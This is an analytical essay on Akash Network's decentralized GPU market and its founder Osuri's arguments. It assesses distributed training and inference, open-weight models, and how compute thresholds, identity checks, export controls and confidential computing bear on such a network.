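These figures are based on one transfer per exchange, a connection that always runs at full speed, and sites that all finish at the same moment. Real networks do worse, though engineers can reduce the delay by letting the GPUs keep computing while data is in transit. The figures also measure how busy the chips are, not how much the model learns. The copies of the model drift apart during 500 separate steps, and averaging them may lose some progress. Douillard and colleagues found that eight groups of chips could communicate 500 times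 less and still match ordinary training, but their models had at most 400 million parameters.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for small sites. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to store the adjustments and some running averages alongside the model. For 70 billion parameters that comes to 1.12 terabytes, which would fill fourteen H100s with no room left for the data. A site in this example therefore needs at least a couple of well-equipped servers. Engineers can split a model across smaller machines, but those machines then have to exchange intermediate results during every step, which brings back the communication problem.

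### Training runs over the internet

Several groups have now trained sizeable models this way. In May 2025 the startup Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The company started with an existing open-weight model and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards good answers. Volunteers' machines produced the answers, and a more trusted group of machines updated the model.

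Covenant-72B went further in March 2026. Its developers trained a model with 72 billion parameters from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words), using machines that anyone could contribute without permission. This is much closer to what Osuri has in mind. Open participation also required scoring each contribution, since a stranger might send useless or malicious updates.

Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a leading model released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, a thousand times as many.

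Two Epoch analyses bear on Osuri's argument, and they are easy to confuse because both use the word "decentralized". *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) is about a single developer linking its own large data centres. Epoch sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across sites spread over thousands of kilometres and concluded that it was feasible without a large increase in cost or training time. Google had already trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. But Epoch expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, because one site is simpler to run.

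This is good evidence that companies can get around local power shortages by training in several places. It doesn't support the case for Akash, because the plan depends on a company that can buy enormous numbers of matching chips and connect them with dedicated high-capacity fibre.

*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) covers the kind of network that Osuri promotes, where many parties contribute machines over ordinary internet connections. Epoch found that the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. But their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, the decentralized runs would catch up in about five years.

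Decentralized training seems unlikely to catch up with the frontier. Growing 20-fold from a tiny base is easy when it takes only a few dozen more participants. Matching the frontier would take as many good chips as the richest companies own, and the chips' owners would have to prefer a shared project to renting them out at market prices. Osuri promised in his ICML abstract to demonstrate "approximately 70% resource utilization" on Akash, but high utilization only shows that tenants rent the machines, which doesn't establish that the machines can train a large model together.

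### Homenode and inference

Homenode, Akash's programme for people with GPUs at home, takes the energy argument furthest. A gaming computer that draws 600 watts needs no new grid connection, and its owner has already paid for the chip. Replacing a 100-megawatt data centre would take about 167,000 such computers, and more if their gaming cards are less efficient than the data centre's chips.

Home machines are badly suited to training large models. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 47 of them to hold the data structures needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model, and many home connections upload at well under 100 megabits per second. People also switch their computers off or want to play games on them in the evening.

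Inference is a much better fit for distributed computing. Each request is independent, so a thousand computers can answer a thousand requests without communicating. A question and its answer usually take up a few kilobytes, and if a machine goes offline halfway through, the network can send the question to another. An RTX 4090 can hold a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but not one with 70 billion, even at half a byte per parameter.

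Home inference could therefore take over some of the simpler work that data centres do now, such as summarising documents or sorting messages. It would not replace the largest models, whose owners are in any case unlikely to put their parameters on strangers' computers. A network like Homenode therefore depends on capable models that people are free to download.

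## Open models, misuse and the regulation of computing power

Osuri's argument for open AI models comes from open-source software. He told Software Engineering Daily that closed projects can go fast but open ones can go far. A company decides quickly because few people have to agree, while an open community argues over its decisions. But outsiders can build on an open project without asking permission, and once enough of them do, it outgrows its closed rivals. He cites Linux, which he says achieved things older Unix systems couldn't, and Kubernetes, which he compares favourably with VMware's commercial products.

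He applied this to AI in The Index's podcast episode *Everything Bagel* (2025), saying that every important technology to reach mass adoption is open source. He added the World Wide Web and Android to his list. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would also be open, and that OpenAI would be "the new AOL", a reference to the company that sold many Americans their first internet access.

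The rule has exceptions. Windows, the iPhone, Google's search engine and Amazon's cloud all reached mass adoption with closed code, and Osuri criticizes Amazon's cloud for that reason. The AOL comparison also does little to support his argument. He said the internet began closed, but its basic protocols were public before AOL existed. The companies that later overtook AOL, such as Google and Facebook, built closed businesses on top of those protocols. OpenAI could likewise lose its lead to another company with closed models.

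### Building a model is unlike building Linux

A programmer can fix a fault in Linux on a laptop, and the maintainers can read the change before they accept it. A model is harder to change this way because its abilities are spread across billions of parameters, produced by one long, expensive computation. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, renting enough of them for that training would cost about $950 million at Akash's November 2026 price. Osuri said in the Software Engineering Daily interview that Akash's community fund for development held about $10 million, which would pay for about 1% of that.

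He thinks tokens can close the gap, and told The Index that crypto is the only way to make open-source AI pay for itself. But his own examples, Linux and Kubernetes, both succeeded without a token, partly because companies pay employees to work on them (he mentions Red Hat and Google himself). Most open-weight models have also come from companies with other income. Meta paid for Llama with advertising revenue, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Such companies can stop releasing models whenever they like, so Osuri is right to worry about funding, but he hasn't shown that a token could raise close to enough.

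Bidhan Roy, a co-host of the podcast and founder of Bagel Network, offered a better answer. Bagel's contributors each use Low-Rank Adaptation to train an adapter, which is an add-on for a finished model. A cryptographic proof shows that the adapter improved the model's test results, so no one has to check how much computing went into it. Osuri liked this and joked that he could train the model by hand as long as the results were good enough. Adapters are the closest thing AI has to Linux patches. But Roy said that Bagel was starting with fine-tuning only, so someone else still has to pay for the base model.

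Publishing a model's parameters also reveals less about how it works than publishing a program's source code does. Osuri says a developer with a question at two in the morning should be able to read the code, or have an AI explain it. That works for Akash's software, but reading DeepSeek's parameters would tell the developer almost nothing. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) rejects the idea that open-weight models are a cure-all for democratization, innovation and accountability. The case for accountability seems the weakest of the three, because people can learn so little from reading the parameters.

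Osuri often says that rivals can fork a project's code but "you cannot fork the community". Other projects have copied Akash's code, in one case so carelessly that the founder's demonstration still showed AKT as the currency. A downloaded AI model, by contrast, works as well as the original and needs no community. Users can therefore keep it even if its developer goes bankrupt or turns against them, but nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous.

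### Open models still need computers

DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which is slightly more than the combined memory of eight H100s but fits in the 1,128 gigabytes of eight H200s. Few people own a machine with eight H200s, so the freedom to download R1 is of little use to anyone who can't find a company willing to rent one out.

Osuri advocates both open models and an open market for compute. The market makes open models more useful, and those models bring customers to it. In February 2025 he said that tenants were using all of Akash's H200s, which he called the best GPUs for DeepSeek, and 70% of its H100s.

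His favourite example is Venice.AI, a chatbot company founded by the crypto entrepreneur Erik Voorhees. Osuri told Blockworks that Voorhees was being priced out of GPUs elsewhere and couldn't get privacy guarantees. He said that Venice gives answers that may be "politically incorrect", that Amazon would shut it down, and that Venice would be impossible without Akash. He gave no example of Amazon shutting down a similar chatbot. The privacy claim was also premature, since Akash had no technical way in 2024 to stop a provider from looking at a tenant's data.

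AkashML is simpler for customers than renting a GPU. It runs open-weight models for them and charges for the text processed. But the operator of a managed service can restrict how people use it. Akash Network's *Terms of Service* for AkashChat, its hosted chatbot, forbid malicious code and harassment and allow the operator to review content and close accounts. Venice avoids such rules by renting machines and running its own service.

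Open models don't depend on Akash in particular. Amazon and Microsoft both offered R1 to their cloud customers within two weeks of its release. Akash matters most for uses that large companies refuse to host, some of them harmless but unpopular and others dangerous.

The origin of the best open models also complicates Osuri's appeal to American leadership. In July 2025, he wrote in CoinDesk that freedom, transparency and trust were America's edge, and that foreign powers could otherwise entrench "centralization, surveillance, and control". That same month, the four top-ranked open models all came from Chinese laboratories, according to *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*.

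He could reply that an American who runs DeepSeek on an American machine sends no data to China. This answers the worry about surveillance, but he also wrote that whoever controls the foundation decides which values guide AI. A model's developer strongly influences its values, and DeepSeek's models tend to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors. Users can retrain the models, though most won't.

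### What Osuri wants from government

Osuri made four requests in the CoinDesk article. The government should:

- offer incentives to build computing infrastructure outside the largest data centres;
- pay for research into distributed computing;
- open federal land and institutions to small computing sites that run on local clean energy;
- streamline support for new energy sources such as advanced nuclear power.

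Osuri wants computing to be available without permission, and he also wants public money and public land. These positions are consistent, and the internet began as a government project. But an official would have to decide which projects count as distributed, and public money usually comes with conditions, which might include requiring providers to find out who their customers are.

A week later, the White House released an AI Action Plan that partly matched his position. It encouraged open models and, MeriTalk reported, called for a commodity-like market in compute to improve access for startups and universities. MeriTalk's sources said that no market of exactly that kind existed. Osuri might cite Akash as an example, but its tenants have to care who supplies their compute, unlike buyers of a commodity.

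His other documented views on regulation are about crypto. According to The Block, Akash set up an advocacy group with a competitor, InFlux Technologies, to press for the separate treatment he wanted for physical networks. He complained to Blockworks about payments, advertising and the legal risk of giving tokens away.

Osuri has no documented position on compute governance, including compute thresholds and SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. His support for a permissionless compute market doesn't imply that he opposes either, because such a market is compatible with legal duties for the developers who use it.

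Overclock's chief financial officer went further in *The Case for Congressional Focus on Decentralized AI* (Wang, 2024), asking Congress for separate rules for decentralized AI, research money and stronger antitrust enforcement. He argued that letting financial regulators oversee decentralized AI because projects issue tokens would be like letting the SEC regulate toothpaste because the manufacturer issues shares. This is a good argument against oversight by financial regulators, but it makes separate rules for decentralized AI harder to defend. If how a company raises money shouldn't determine who regulates its products, who owns the computers shouldn't determine which safety rules apply to a chatbot. Wang also wanted guidelines on accountability in decentralized networks, but didn't say whether the tenant, the provider or the software's developers should be accountable.

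### Training thresholds barely affect Akash

Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training a leading model takes a large number of specialised chips, which governments can detect, count and withhold. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide. Very few companies make the chips, so a government has few to deal with. The concentration that Osuri complains about therefore makes this kind of regulation practical.

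Akash makes regulating computing power easier in some ways because its usage data is public. Osuri insists that this data should be as open as Akash's code, and anyone can look up the number of active leases, the providers and the daily spending. Amazon doesn't publish data this detailed. But Akash also makes regulation harder, because tenants appear on the ledger only as wallet addresses and no central operator can order every provider to refuse a particular tenant.

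California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must report serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish their safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk.

Akash listed 64 H100s in 2024. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, they would take 124 years to reach the Californian threshold:

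| Training computation | H100 hours | Time on 64 H100s | Rent at $2.73 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (California) | 69 million | 124 years | $190 million |
| 10^25 (EU) | 6.9 million | 12 years | $19 million |
| 5 × 10^23 (Covenant-72B) | 347,000 | 226 days | $950,000 |

The real times would be even longer, because these assume that the chips never wait for one another. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. But it defined a cluster as having a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, which is far more than any provider on Akash has.

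Thresholds could matter more to the large volunteer projects that Osuri hopes for. If their compute keeps growing 20-fold a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass 10^26 operations around the end of 2027. This could happen even if decentralized training never reaches the frontier, because passing a fixed threshold is much easier than catching up with the richest companies. A regulator would then have to decide who the developer is. The obvious candidate is the team that organises the training run, but a project could be set up without such a team.

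Small jobs are the bigger gap in a compute threshold. Dhanani, the Columbia student, needed only about 3 × 10^18 operations for his fine-tuning job, or one 33-millionth of California's threshold. Most fine-tuning is as harmless as his, but the same technique can weaken a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. People who do this start with a model that someone else has already trained, so a threshold for training new models won't cover them.

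### Identity checks and remote access

Rules about who may rent computing power would affect Akash far more. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some large training runs. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule. The customer checks are based on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so his administration could revive them without a new law.

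A provider with three servers can't spread the cost of identity checks over millions of customers, as a company like Amazon can, and 20 minutes of paperwork would have wiped out the profit on Dhanani's $8 rental. Osuri could fairly say that such a rule would strengthen the hyperscalers. Akash Console, the card-payment site, could check each customer once on behalf of every provider, but it would then become the gatekeeper that a permissionless market is supposed to do without.

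Export controls raise a similar problem. The United States restricts sales of H100s to China, but renting one over the internet generally doesn't count as an export. Guidance from May 2025 makes an exception where a provider knows that a customer will train AI for certain military or weapons purposes. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act and sent it to the Senate. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted chips. Under such a law, an Akash provider would need to know where its tenants are and who owns them. A thousand GPUs are too few to change the balance of power between two countries, but they could be very useful to a small group.

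The government can also restrict access to the models themselves. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Xu mentions an official action that barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. A company can enforce such an order on a closed model because users need the company to give them access. Once people have downloaded an open model, controlling the computers that run it is one of the few ways left to restrict its use. Compute governance therefore becomes more important as open models improve, which is uncomfortable for someone who wants people to be able to use both models and computing power without permission.

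### Osuri's answer on North Korea

Blockworks asked Osuri how providers know that they aren't training a language model for North Korea. He answered that the provider is "ultimately" liable for whom it serves. Akash gives providers tools to learn about their tenants, he said, "even though there's no identifying information". Providers can look at IP addresses, which give a rough location, and scan outgoing traffic for signs of abuse. He said Akash works with the Secret Service and the FBI. He also described an attack on one of Akash's community servers by a group he thought was North Korean, which had found access keys left in a private code repository.

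Osuri's answer was candid, but the tools he described are better suited to other kinds of misuse. Scanning traffic can expose a machine that attacks websites or hosts illegal pages, but it could miss a training job, which can run for days while sending almost nothing to the outside world. IP addresses help against careless users, but a competent North Korean group would connect through a computer in another country.

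The state of the moderation tools is also unclear. Akash Network's 2023 proposal *Praetor (Provider Client) Funding* included a moderation interface for providers, and Osuri told Software Engineering Daily that providers could choose to use moderation tools connected to federal databases. But *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) proposed building tools to block unwanted programs, with an estimated completion date of 31 December 2026. It was still marked as a draft when Murty last updated it in July 2025. Providers may well have had some monitoring software in 2024, but Osuri made it sound more complete than it was. Murty's stated motive was to protect providers and their brands, a narrower aim than preventing misuse.

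Making the provider liable seems reasonable for a professional data centre with lawyers, but it is much harder on someone with a gaming computer. People who join Homenode must give Overclock Labs their name, email address and wallet address. The company's *Terms of Service* (2026) exclude anyone from North Korea, Iran and other sanctioned places, and make the computer's owner responsible for complying with the laws that apply to his part in the service. The owner may therefore carry legal risk for a tenant whose name he doesn't know.

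Akash's planned verification system won't fix this, because it gives providers no information about tenants. According to the 2026 funding proposal republished by Polkachu, the system will let tenants choose providers by verified tier.

### Confidential computing

In July 2026 Akash began offering confidential computing, which prevents a provider from seeing what a tenant is doing. In *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*, Osuri admitted that tenants had previously relied on providers' reputations, on audits and on the assumption that operators had no time or reason to look. Relying on these was tolerable for a game server but not for medical records.

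A tenant requests the feature by adding one line to the order. The program then runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the machine's administrator can't read it. The tenant can check that this protection is genuine through a process called attestation. The tenant sends the machine a random number, the hardware returns a signed report containing that number, and the tenant checks the signature against certificates from the chipmaker.

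Osuri acknowledges that asking for a sealed machine doesn't prove that you have one, and that his published example skips attestation. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, data passing directly between GPUs isn't encrypted. This matters for a model the size of R1, which has to be split across several GPUs. Akash Network's official documentation, *Confidential Compute*, still labels the feature experimental.

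A hospital can't responsibly put patient records on a stranger's computer without a feature like this, and a company that has spent millions on a model might now consider renting from a small provider. But the feature undermines Osuri's answer about North Korea. He said that the provider is liable for the tenant's conduct, and now Akash helps the tenant hide that conduct from the provider. The provider can still see IP addresses, the volume of traffic and probably which public software package the tenant asked for, but not the prompts, the answers or the training data.

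Hyperscalers also sell confidential computing, but Amazon has its customer's account and payment details even when it can't see the work. A tenant who pays for Akash by card leaves similar records. One who pays from a crypto wallet can hide both name and work from the provider, which would leave investigators with much less evidence.

Providers could avoid this combination by offering sealed machines only to tenants who identify themselves. This would protect the hospital, which would lose very little privacy by identifying itself. Attestation might also let tenants prove to a provider that they are running an approved program without revealing their data. But someone would have to keep the list of approved programs, and tenants would need that person's permission to run anything else.
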